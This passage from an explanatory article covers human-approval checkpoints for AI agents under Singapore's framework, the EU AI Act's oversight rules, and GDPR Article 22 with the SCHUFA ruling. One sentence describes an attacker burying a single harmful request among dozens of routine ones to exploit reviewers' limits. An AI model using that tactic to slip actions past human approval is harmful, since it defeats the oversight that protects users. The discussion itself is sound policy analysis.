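Singapore's government similarly advises organisations, in its framework for agents, to set checkpoints that "require human approval, especially before sensitive actions are executed". The framework lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A developer who gets a hundred prompts a day would see far fewer under this scheme, if the software recognises which actions qualify. The country's Cyber Security Agency, in its draft guidance on securing agents,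 treats the exploitation of reviewers' cognitive limits as a separate risk. An attacker could, for example, bury one harmful request among dozens of routine ones.

### Can software take the reviewer's place?

Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so the provider of a high-risk system couldn't satisfy it with a permission checker alone. The article doesn't forbid automated checks that help those people. For ordinary security tools, the Act lets companies replace human approval altogether, as the makers of coding agents have largely done.

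The Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on a match until two people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because a second person who signs whatever the first has confirmed adds nothing. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistakes, since both see the same computer-generated match. In Skitka's simulator, a second crew member made no difference.

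The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts full automation more broadly. Its Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether having a human make the final decision avoids the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a bank that automatically flags customers as fraudsters couldn't escape the rule merely by having an employee click to close each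 account. But most decisions by permission checkers and alert filters concern commands and network traffic and have no legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person, so the rule seldom applies to them.
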